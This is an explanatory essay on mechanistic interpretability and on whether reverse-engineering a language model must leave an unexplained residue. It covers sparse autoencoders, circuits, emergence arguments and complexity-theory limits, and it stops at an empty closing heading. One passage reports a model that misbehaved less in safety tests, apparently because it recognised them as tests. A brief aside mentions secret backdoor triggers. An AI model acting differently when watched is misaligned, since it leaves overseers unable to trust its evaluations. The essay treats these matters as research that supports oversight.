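# Emergence, reducibility and the unexplained residue in reverse-engineered neural networks

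## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a network, and what is left over?

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding components inside it, working out what each one does, and showing how they produce the behaviour together. Most of this work now concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often call it reverse engineering, although nobody wrote a design for them to recover. Engineers specify a training procedure, which adjusts the network's numerical weights until its predictions are good, and the method the network uses results from that process.

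Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that, oddly, a researcher has every weight, can compute the output for any input and can change any number inside the network, yet still does not understand the system. The researcher lacks a description that is much shorter than the list of weights, that a person can follow, and that explains how the network gets from input to output. More measurement would not provide it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, divide the practical work of reverse-engineering into four steps: splitting the network into components, describing them, establishing how they interact, and checking the resulting account against the real network.

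Every attempt so far to explain a language model in terms of its parts has left a residue, meaning something about the network that the explanation doesn't cover. The methods for splitting networks into parts may still be poor and will improve. Or some important properties may arise from interactions spread so widely over the network that no manageable set of parts explains them. Deciding between these two readings requires knowing what the methods do and exactly what they leave unexplained.

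### From tokens to activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of d numbers. That vector is the initial value of the *residual stream*, a running total at each token position that every later layer reads and adds to.

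Each layer adds two things. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, and each head computes, for a given position, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and then adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of their contents. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. The numbers in the middle of that calculation are the MLP's neurons. If h₀ is the starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ are what attention and the MLP add in layer k, then after n layers

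hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

(The formula omits normalisation, a rescaling that for any fixed input is roughly multiplication by a constant.) A final matrix turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the network converts into probabilities for the next token. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. Most of the methods below break activations into parts.

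In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this additive form as one reason transformers are suitable for mechanistic analysis, since it splits the residual stream into contributions from individual components. But each contribution depends, through nonlinear functions, on all the contributions before it. The sum therefore shows how much a given MLP wrote and in which direction, but not why.

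### Neurons, features and superposition

Early work started with individual neurons, which seem like the natural parts of a network. A neuron has an obvious interpretation if it fires only on the word "blue" and shifts the output towards blue things when a researcher increases its activation. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader, so a label for one explains little.

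Researchers have therefore moved from neurons to *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space, the d-dimensional space in which activations are points. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, so that a feature's activity must both predict whether the property is present and influence what the network does with it. They warn that a direction that passes both tests may be only one of several places where the network represents that property.

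In this picture an activation is a weighted sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, in which each w is a feature's direction and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. In *superposition*, a network represents more than d features by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this causes interference, because reading off one feature also picks up any overlapping feature that is present.

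Overlap between feature directions does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. For example, three feature directions of length 1 can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −½, which a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, reading along either of their directions gives ½, half the true strength.

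Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because each neuron would contribute to many overlapping directions, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Shi and colleagues note that perpendicular features also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions don't line up with the neuron axes, and Barez and colleagues list evidence that some representations are not well described by directions. These doubts matter for the residue because a method that assumes sparse, overlapping directions may fit badly wherever that assumption is false.

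### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock from examples. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z, often several times longer than h or more, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

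z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D form the learned dictionary. Each entry in that dictionary is a *latent*, and a latent may or may not match a feature that the network itself uses. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, which researchers have nicknamed "dark matter". The second, the sparsity term, adds up the absolute values in z and so pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets how heavily the sparsity term counts, and a larger λ gives sparser descriptions but larger errors. Some of the residue therefore results from the choice of λ. Without the sparsity term, an SAE could reconstruct activations much better, but so many latents would be active at once that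 nobody could interpret the result.

Two figures describe an SAE's position on this trade-off. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token. Training uses the sum of absolute values as a stand-in for L0 because a count of non-zero entries has a slope of zero almost everywhere and gives the optimiser nothing to follow; some later designs avoid the substitute and simply keep the k largest entries. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is

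FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that always answered with the mean would score 1.

An SAE describes the vectors at one point in the network but not the computation that turned one vector into the next. A *transcoder* is a sparse substitute for a layer's computation. It receives the layer's input and learns to produce the layer's output using a few active latents.

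The FVU is easy to misread, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose a network produces just two activations, (3, 4) and (−3, −4). Their mean is zero, and each has squared length 9 + 16 = 25, for a total of 50. If a dictionary rebuilds them as (3, 3) and (−3, −3), the errors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a total squared length of 2. The FVU is 2/50, or 4%, and people would ordinarily say that the dictionary explains 96% of the variance.

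Suppose the next layer subtracts the first number from the second and answers "yes" for a positive result and "no" for a negative one. It gets 1 and −1 on the true activations, hence "yes" and "no", but 0 both times on the reconstructions. The missing 4% contains all the information that decides the answer. If the next layer used only the first number, the same 4% would make no difference. FVU measures how long the missing vectors are, but length alone does not determine which directions later layers use. Barez and colleagues therefore list a separate measure, loss recovery. To compute it, a researcher feeds the reconstructions back into the network and records how much of its predictive performance survives.

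### Circuits and ablation

A dictionary provides parts, but explaining a behaviour also requires knowing how they connect. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The components can be as large as a whole MLP or as small as a single latent.

Given the sequence A B C A B, many models predict C. In the standard example of reverse-engineering, researchers traced this prediction to two attention heads in a small two-layer, attention-only model. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also carries information about the B before it. At the latest B, the second head, called an induction head, attends to that position and raises the score of C. This is a full explanation because it can be stated in words and holds for other tokens too.

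Researchers test such a claim by *ablation*, in which they remove a component, or replace its output with a neutral value, and measure how the behaviour changes. A circuit is necessary if ablating it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything else is ablated. A sufficient circuit is also called *faithful*, in the sense researchers commonly use when scoring circuits. To be *complete*, a circuit must also include everything that contributes to the behaviour, including backup components.

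The results of these tests depend on which neutral value replaces a component's output. It can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a component that gives the same non-zero output on every example of a task. A circuit that omits this component will probably score very badly if the experimenter sets the component's output to zero. The same circuit in the same network scores very well if the experimenter uses the component's output from another example, because that replacement changes nothing.

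An explanation with a good score may still not match how the network computes its outputs, since two programs can agree on every answer in a test set and reach those answers differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well.

### Three things called "unexplained"

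When researchers report that some share of a model remains unexplained, they may mean any of three quantities.

One measure of what is left over is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of activation variance that the explanation doesn't capture. It is specific to a particular place in the network and a particular body of text, and it averages over both the tokens and the directions in the activation vector.

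Researchers can also measure residue in causal paths. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, replace a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of later layers as well as their own. They then graph how active latents influence each other and the output for one prompt. Because the transcoders are inexact, the graph also needs *error nodes*, which add the reconstruction error so that the total matches the real model. An error node feeds other nodes but has no inputs, so researchers can't trace a path back beyond it. The measure of residue is the share of influence on the output that comes through error nodes. To compute it, they take the absolute value of each connection, rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths, direct and indirect.

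The last kind of residue is a count of prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied these graphs to one of Anthropic's production models and estimated the share of prompts they tried for which the graph gave them "satisfying insight". The remaining prompts are the residue. They call the share difficult to quantify precisely, and it rests on their own judgement of when they had learned something.

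None of these can be calculated from another. In the toy dictionary above, an error of 4% of the variance carries the whole causal effect. Averaging can also make the measures differ. Suppose a dictionary rebuilds 999 prompts perfectly and fails completely on the thousandth. If all the prompts contribute equally to the variance, the FVU is 0.1%, but on the last prompt every path that should run through a latent runs through an error node. Finally, if a latent receives +5 from other latents, +3 from one error node and −3 from another, the errors cancel, but they still account for 6/11 of its measured input because the measure uses absolute values.

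The count of prompts is even further removed, because it depends on what a reader learns from each graph. A graph with no error nodes could have too many latents and connections for anyone to learn from, while a graph full of error nodes can show one clear and interesting path. Some gaps also never appear as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues hold each prompt's attention patterns fixed, so their graphs show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. On a prompt that calls for an induction head, the graph shows that the model predicted a name because the name occurred earlier in the text. It omits everything that made the A B C A B account an explanation, and the share of influence from error nodes does not reflect that omission.

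Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training text might have learned a different function from the layer it replaces, and so give wrong outputs on unfamiliar input. A reported percentage of "unexplained" therefore cannot support either reading of the residue unless we know which quantity it measures and on what text.

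## Why might a network's behaviour not reduce to its parts?

The pessimistic reading of the residue rests largely on an argument about what kind of system a neural network is. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott make it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. They don't number their steps, but the argument comes down to five premises:

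1. A large language model is a complex system, in which a huge number of components interact through countless weak, nonlinear connections.
2. The important properties of such a system are emergent. They appear in the whole and not in the components, so a researcher who studies components one at a time will miss them.
3. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and it is unlikely that anyone could condense them into an explanation that a person can grasp.
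4. An explanation short enough to grasp leaves out edge cases, which is often where the risks are.
5. After more than a decade of work, none of the field's findings has stood the test of time.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should plan on the mechanistic approach failing, and should start from a model's high-level properties, as meteorologists do with the weather.

### Weak connections between which parts?

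Premise 1 is plausible if the components are neurons, but the number and strength of the connections depend on what counts as a component. Suppose a network represents a feature as a direction spread evenly over 100 neurons, so that each neuron takes the value 0.1 when the feature is present at strength 1. The next layer reads the feature by multiplying each value by 0.1 and adding the results. A researcher who lists connections between neurons finds 100, each carrying 0.01, or 1% of the effect, while one who knows the direction can treat it as a single component with one connection of strength 1.

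Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who started much of this research, described real cases from image-recognition networks in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A weight means little on its own, but researchers can interpret it once they know what the two units it connects respond to. A unit that detects cars, for example, gets its input from units that detect windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Researchers understood one network's curve detectors well enough to write a replacement circuit by hand. Olah also warned that superposition is much more common in language models, and that unknown behaviours may suddenly appear until researchers can untangle it. So premise 1 might be true of neurons but false of features, though nobody has yet shown whether this is the case for large language models.

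### Four claims that go by the name of emergence

Premise 2 is harder to test because "more than the sum of its parts" can mean at least four things.

*Strong emergence* is the most radical answer. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), calls a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from all the facts about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case. A language model's behaviour is not strongly emergent, and Hendrycks and Hiscott don't claim it is. Anyone with the weights, the input and the random numbers used to pick tokens can calculate the output.

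*Weak emergence* is a more modest idea, which Mark Bedau set out in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A weakly emergent property does follow from the parts and their rules, but one can derive it only by simulating them step by step. A model's reply to a particular prompt may well fit this definition. The output of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint, also fits it. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find a new file's fingerprint is to carry out the steps, yet the whole procedure fits on a few pages and engineers know what each step does. A single output can therefore be weakly emergent even when the mechanism that produces it is completely explained.

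*Non-aggregativity* comes from William Wimsatt, who proposed in *Aggregativity* (1997) that a property of a whole is a mere aggregate if it meets four conditions:

- it stays the same when one rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones;
- it changes only in amount when one adds or removes parts;
- it stays the same when one takes the system apart and puts it together again in a different way;
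- the parts don't help or hinder each other in producing it.

The mass of a heap of stones very nearly meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions for aggregativity. Wimsatt counts a property as emergent to the extent that it fails these conditions, but he thinks an emergent property can still have a reductive explanation. The two-head induction circuit fails all four. If the heads change places, the second no longer receives the information it needs. Removing one head destroys the mechanism rather than just weakening it. Running the heads separately on the original text and adding their outputs doesn't restore it, and each head is useful for this task only because of the other. Researchers can nonetheless explain the circuit fully. Nearly every machine that does anything interesting is non-aggregative, so this sense of emergence can't support the pessimistic conclusion either.

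The last claim, *mere length*, is that an explanation in terms of parts exists but is too long for a person to take in. Premise 3 is a claim of this kind. Length alone would make the work slow and expensive, but people manage very long explanations if they can break them into pieces.

The argument needs a stronger version of weak emergence than the one about single outputs. It must cover general facts about behaviour, such as whether a model will ever deceive its users, and hold for every set of parts that people could work with. If such facts could be derived only by running the whole model on input after input, no choice of parts would help. None of the five premises states this stronger version, and the induction circuit is a counterexample to it for at least one general fact about one small network. Whether it holds for the behaviours people worry about in large models is an empirical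 question.

### What would count as emergence in a language model?

Complexity scientists normally expect emergence to make a system easier to explain. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that emergence requires at least a coarse-graining, meaning a smaller set of variables that replaces the microscopic ones, and a compressed description in those variables that still predicts what the system does. Someone who knows the coarse variables should gain little by also knowing the weights and activations.

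They add five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new organisation appears as the system grows; the change is abrupt, as in a phase transition; the system itself uses compressed representations; it finds a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities; and abilities from one task carry over to others.

AI researchers often use "emergence" differently, to mean abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Krakauer and colleagues don't accept such jumps as sufficient evidence of emergence. Some jumps become gradual improvements under a more continuous measure of success, and a test score doesn't show whether the network has reorganised internally. They also doubt that examples from physics carry over directly. In a fluid, order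 arises from vast numbers of near-identical molecules, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. Training a network adjusts every weight individually and draws on an enormous body of structured text, which they call "knowledge-in" emergence. For this second kind, they want evidence from inside the system.

One possible example of emergence is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like a coarse-grained model of the game. But Krakauer and colleagues note that another study described this representation as a large bag of heuristics (narrow rules that each apply to some positions), and that there was only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict legal moves. They consider the evidence for emergence in language models suggestive but incomplete.

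On this definition, premise 2 supports the opposite conclusion. If a model's behaviour is emergent, there is a short description, at some level, that predicts it, and researchers can look for it. The bad case for interpretability is a network without emergence. Krakauer and colleagues describe this case too: training could fit the network's internal variables to the details of the world one after another, so that no coarse-grained model ever forms.

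In their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain a model in terms a person can grasp, but they also write that higher-level analysis is often enough to understand or predict a complex system. These claims are in tension, though they could both be true if high-level descriptions capture typical behaviour and miss the edge cases. But then premise 4 counts against their own programme too.

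### Must an explanation fit in one head?

Hendrycks and Hiscott contrast a model that takes up terabytes with an explanation of less than a kilobyte, roughly a paragraph, which is at least a billion times smaller. They suggest that if so short an explanation were possible, the model itself could probably be orders of magnitude smaller.

That inference confuses the mechanism with its contents. One sentence can explain how a telephone directory works, but the directory itself can't be reduced to a sentence because most of it is names and numbers. Some of a language model's terabytes presumably store facts in a similar way. This reply is weaker for skills that depend on weighing many small cues. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the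 problem long ago. He is probably right about simple rules, but a large set of rules can still be made of separate parts, as with Olah's cars, windows and wheels.

An explanation of a network should not be expected to fit in a paragraph. Olah compares reverse-engineering a network to reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and suspects that any interesting network would be harder. He sees a wide middle ground between trivial and impossible, and proposes to understand small portions of a network rigorously and extend that understanding gradually. Few people, if any, hold the whole kernel in mind, but a programmer can look up the part that handles a given task and read it. An explanation of a network could likewise be enormous, provided it was modular and searchable.

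A comment on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes the best case against this reply. It argues that even if a person only has to answer particular questions, and takes in just the relevant detail each time, being certain of an answer still requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would overturn it, which takes all the detail again. The commenter allows that less-than-certain arguments might be enough, but finds that even these are difficult to make about networks in practice.

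A researcher can explain why a model answered "Austin" on one occasion by finding the paths that were active on that prompt, but showing that the model will never help with a certain crime requires knowing something about every path. Programmers reduce the same problem in software by building barriers, so that one program can't write into another's memory. A transformer has no such barriers, because all its layers share one residual stream. A researcher who wants a modular explanation would therefore have to find separations that nobody built in and that training may not have produced.

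Premise 4, on edge cases, holds up better than the premise about terabytes. If an explanation covers 99.9% of requests and a service answers a million a day, it misses a thousand answers a day, and these won't be a random sample if someone is looking for inputs that make the model misbehave. Some experts in the methods share the view behind this premise. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, say they think networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also affects performance. In their view, the field has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the tail.

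An unexplained case is less dangerous if we know it is unexplained. Error nodes partly help with this, because they mark some of the gaps on each prompt. Nanda and colleagues are willing to ignore the messy heuristics or put bounds on their effect, but nobody has a reliable way to set such bounds for a large model.

### What does removing a layer show?

Hendrycks and Hiscott offer one piece of experimental evidence for premise 2, though they give no figures. They say that models often behave much the same overall when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation between components matters far more than any component in isolation.

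The small effect of removing a layer has a simpler explanation. The residual stream still carries everything the other layers wrote, so little will change if the missing layer made only a small adjustment or if another layer does the same job. For example, if two layers can each supply a needed piece of information, removing either one has no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour. This redundancy is easy to describe in terms of parts, since either layer is enough. If the behaviour really depended on the organisation of the whole, we would expect losing a layer to do more damage. "Overall behaviour" is also an average, so removing a layer that matters only for rare inputs could have little effect on it. The test can therefore miss the same edge cases that make short explanations risky.

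The finding complicates ablation, since a redundant component looks useless when researchers remove it alone. Nanda and colleagues list a related obstacle, *self-repair*, in which the rest of the network compensates for the removed part, so the intervention gives no clean measurement. Redundancy and self-repair make parts harder to identify, but they don't show that the network has none.

### How much does a poor record prove?

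Hendrycks and Hiscott cite five lines of work in support of premise 5. Feature visualisations, which show what most excites a neuron in an image classifier, were often strange and abstract. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset responded to other kinds in a second. A DeepMind team spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that worked less well after a slight change in the task's format. Finally, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

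Not all of these failures bear on the question. Saliency maps describe the input and never identified parts of the mechanism. We would expect the BERT result if neurons are the wrong parts to study. The Chinchilla result is more relevant because the team found a circuit in a large model that explained only some of the behaviour.

How much such a poor record should change someone's view depends on how soon they expected success. Someone might start with even odds that full explanation is impossible, and think this record would be 95% likely if that were true and 80% likely if full explanation were merely very hard. The record should then raise their probability of impossibility from 50% to about 54%. If they instead expected a feasible programme to have succeeded by now, and so put the 80% figure at 30%, that probability should rise to 76%. Olah's comparison with the Linux kernel suggests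 a result closer to the first.

The track record of interpretability research is also disputed. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the number of success stories was rising fast. Nanda and colleagues claim "genuine partial progress", including the discovery that models sometimes plan ahead, and attribute this progress to incomplete but useful understanding.

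### Where researchers stand

Hendrycks favours *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress those patterns. He and Hiscott report that the method has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, and they want less money and effort spent on the mechanistic approach.

Nanda's team has moved some way in this direction, for different reasons. Until 2025 it aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, and in December 2025 the team announced a "pragmatic" programme. It now picks a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest method first and measures success on the task. The team holds up as an example an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved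 in 0% of certain safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of what went on inside the model.

A critic who linked to the AI Frontiers essay called the team's change of course "entirely foreseeable" in a comment on the announcement. The announcement cites superposition across layers, self-repair, the growing role of long conversations and tool use, and a reconstruction error in learned dictionaries that "shows no signs of going away". It doesn't endorse the emergence argument, and the team says it can't rule out that the ambitious goal would succeed with more time and investment.

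Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI giving his personal view, defends that goal. He thinks methods based on understanding are more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give warning before they fail. As evidence of progress, he notes that in 2022 researchers needed over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to account for one simple behaviour, and they left out the MLPs. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models trained to have few connections rather than in an existing model. Gao admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests the field has devised, and that full understanding "might not even be possible". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* likewise calls the work a very ambitious bet.

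Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more confident. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably diagnoses problems even in very advanced models. He set 2027 as Anthropic's target for detecting most model problems. He calls the mechanisms inside networks "emergent", but means only that nobody designed them. By his figures, the company had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, out of perhaps a billion or more, or about 3%. A reliable scan could fall well short of full reverse-engineering. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a hospital MRI doesn't trace thoughts neuron by neuron.

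*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way around premise 3, which is to train AI assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations and let people question them. The full explanation would not have to fit in a human mind, but people would have to trust the assistants' answers or find ways to test them.

Lee Sharkey, whose team at the company Goodfire develops methods for splitting up a network's weights, has continued to work on reverse-engineering in 2026. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied that approach to a language model in May. But in a description of their current research for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Sharkey and his colleague Lucius Bushnaq write that they are "not yet confident" they have the right type of description. They suspect that manifolds, which are curved surfaces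 in the space of a network's computations, may describe the network more concisely than dictionary entries or pieces of the weights.

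## Do mathematical results rule out a complete explanation?

Sharkey and Bushnaq suspect that researchers may be using the wrong type of description. If a theorem showed that no type of description could be complete, there would be little point in looking for a better one. Several authors have made roughly this kind of argument, using information theory, the theory of computation and the theory of causal models.

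### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model and its explanation as two functions from inputs to outputs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. According to the Complexity Gap Theorem, if f is the model, g is the explanation and

K(g) < K(f) − c,

then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x. The constant c depends only on the kind of machine for which one writes the programs.

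To prove this, suppose g and f gave the same output on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem allows a complete explanation but sets a minimum length for one, which Rao proves is exactly K(f). For a shorter explanation, the theorem guarantees only one differing input, which is very little. Suppose a page of rules matches a network everywhere except on one random string of 1,000 tokens, to which the network gives an odd reply. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, specifying that string takes about 17,000 bits, so the network is about 17,000 bits more complex than the rules, and the theorem applies. The exception would matter if someone had planted the string as a secret trigger, but the theorem doesn't show where the exceptions lie or how many there are.

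A network stored in a huge file doesn't necessarily have a huge K(f). Repeating the training exactly would produce the same network, so K(f) can't be much larger than the combined size of the training code, the data and the random seed. For a network that learned arithmetic from computer-generated examples, that may be a few kilobytes, however many weights it has. This bound is less helpful for a large language model, because the training text usually takes up more space than the weights. The size of the weights then gives a tighter upper limit, but no general method exists for calculating K(f) itself.

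K is a poor measure of what people can understand, because the shortest program that produces the network may be the training script, which does not show how the network works.

Rao derives an error-complexity trade-off from the theorem. Let ε(k) be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve. If k < K(f) − c, then

ε(k) ≥ the smallest distance between any output f(x) and a different output y.

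For a yes-or-no classifier, where a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, this means only that a shorter explanation is wrong somewhere. If the outputs are real numbers, two different outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the bound falls to zero. The right-hand side doesn't contain k, so the bound is the same for an explanation slightly shorter than the model and for one a million times shorter. The proof also covers only worst-case error, and a mistake on one input in a billion would hardly affect the average error.

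Rao's result on random functions has more force. If a coin toss decides the yes-or-no answer for every possible input, the proof shows that almost certainly any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers gets at least a quarter of them wrong. The paper wrongly claims this for explanations almost as long as the table, since storing three quarters of the table and guessing the rest gets only about one in eight answers wrong. A network that predicts unfamiliar text better than chance is not a random table. But the facts it has memorised may be closer to one.

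### Computational irreducibility

A process is *computationally irreducible* if no method can predict its outcome with less work than running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram applies this idea to machine learning. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026), he thinks that people who insist on understandable systems give up the power of irreducible processes. Critics of interpretability have gone further, arguing that the most efficient way to predict an AI system's behaviour is to run it in its environment, because that environment reacts to the system, and that data about its internals offer no shortcut.

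This is close to weak emergence, and the SHA-256 example applies here too. Even when predicting an outcome takes a lot of computation, general facts about the program may be easy to establish. If a program applies SHA-256 a million times in a row, starting from some file, and then prints "done", anyone who reads it can tell what it will print and that it will never delete the file. Questions about the safety of AI systems are often more like asking whether the program will delete the file than asking what the final hash will be.

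Nobody has proved that a language model is irreducible, and there is some evidence of shortcuts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites pruning studies which suggest that only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections are critical to its performance. A smaller network that does the same job is a modest shortcut.

The critics are right that a full account of a model would not predict its conversation with someone whose replies nobody can foresee, but it would still show how the model would respond to each possible reply. Running a model in its exact environment is a poor safety test if that environment is the real world, because the model could do the harm we are worried about during the test.

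### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng argues for a stronger conclusion, that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones that human-readable rules can't fully capture. The argument relies on *expert systems*, programs popular in the 1980s that followed if-then rules collected from human experts. If someone could fully explain a language model, Cheng reasons, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input and be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have historically proved strictly weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that the rules can't cover everything the model does, and that the capabilities they miss are the valuable ones.

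Cheng's argument is weakest where it moves from the failure of past rule sets to the failure of all possible ones. The rule sets people wrote by interviewing experts were not good enough, but that is little evidence about a set of a billion rules that researchers might extract from a trained network. A model's own program already consists of steps a person can read individually, such as "multiply these two numbers". If such steps count as human-readable rules, a complete set exists. Otherwise, Cheng needs a separate argument that nothing between them and the rules of the 1980s would work. The hand-written curve detectors that Olah described are a small counterexample to that claim.

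The conclusion also goes beyond the argument. The rules could fail to capture some of a model's capabilities and still capture some of the valuable ones.

Cheng argues that adding more rules would not be enough, because the variables involved are continuous and coupled, meaning that each depends on the others. The example is Cook Ding, who carves an ox with perfect skill in a parable from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Chinese text. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force behind it, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng thinks no number of discrete rules can capture such relations. But science routinely deals with coupled variables. Every planet pulls on every other, for example, and one short equation describes the pull. A language model also already runs as a discrete program on a digital computer, with numbers of limited precision,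 so discrete rules do capture all of it. Whether shorter or clearer rules could do the same is an open question.

Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem against the hope that models could explain themselves. The theorem limits which statements a formal system can prove, but a program can contain a full description of itself, and some programs print their own source code. Cheng still sees interpretability as useful for narrowing the most dangerous blind spots and building local causal understanding.

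### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A good explanation might exist but take too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove results of this kind for multi-layer perceptrons. One of their problems gives a network, an input and a number u, and asks for a circuit of at most u neurons that by itself produces the network's output on that input. A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to try one by one.

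Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but a fast method that always found one would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is probably harder still, because even checking a candidate may take too long. The difficulty remains even for shallow networks. If standard assumptions hold, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a circuit close to the smallest size.

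These worst-case results imply that every fast method fails on some networks, but not necessarily on the ones that training produces. Engineers routinely solve large instances of some NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest borrowing their techniques to find circuits that only have to work on known inputs. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against it. Difficulty in finding a circuit is also not evidence of emergence, because even a small, simple circuit can be very hard to find.

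Some useful questions are easier to answer. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the output and includes at least one neuron whose removal is known to break the circuit. To find one, a researcher can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The circuit may still contain many neurons that aren't needed, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think that a well-known automated method, which removes one component at a time if the effect is small, is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would help explain why the method's circuits are often larger than necessary and fail outside the data used to find them.

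Researchers can also test for redundancy if they limit the test to a few components. A set of 20 has about a million subsets, and a computer can remove each one in turn and check whether the behaviour remains.

### Too many explanations for one network

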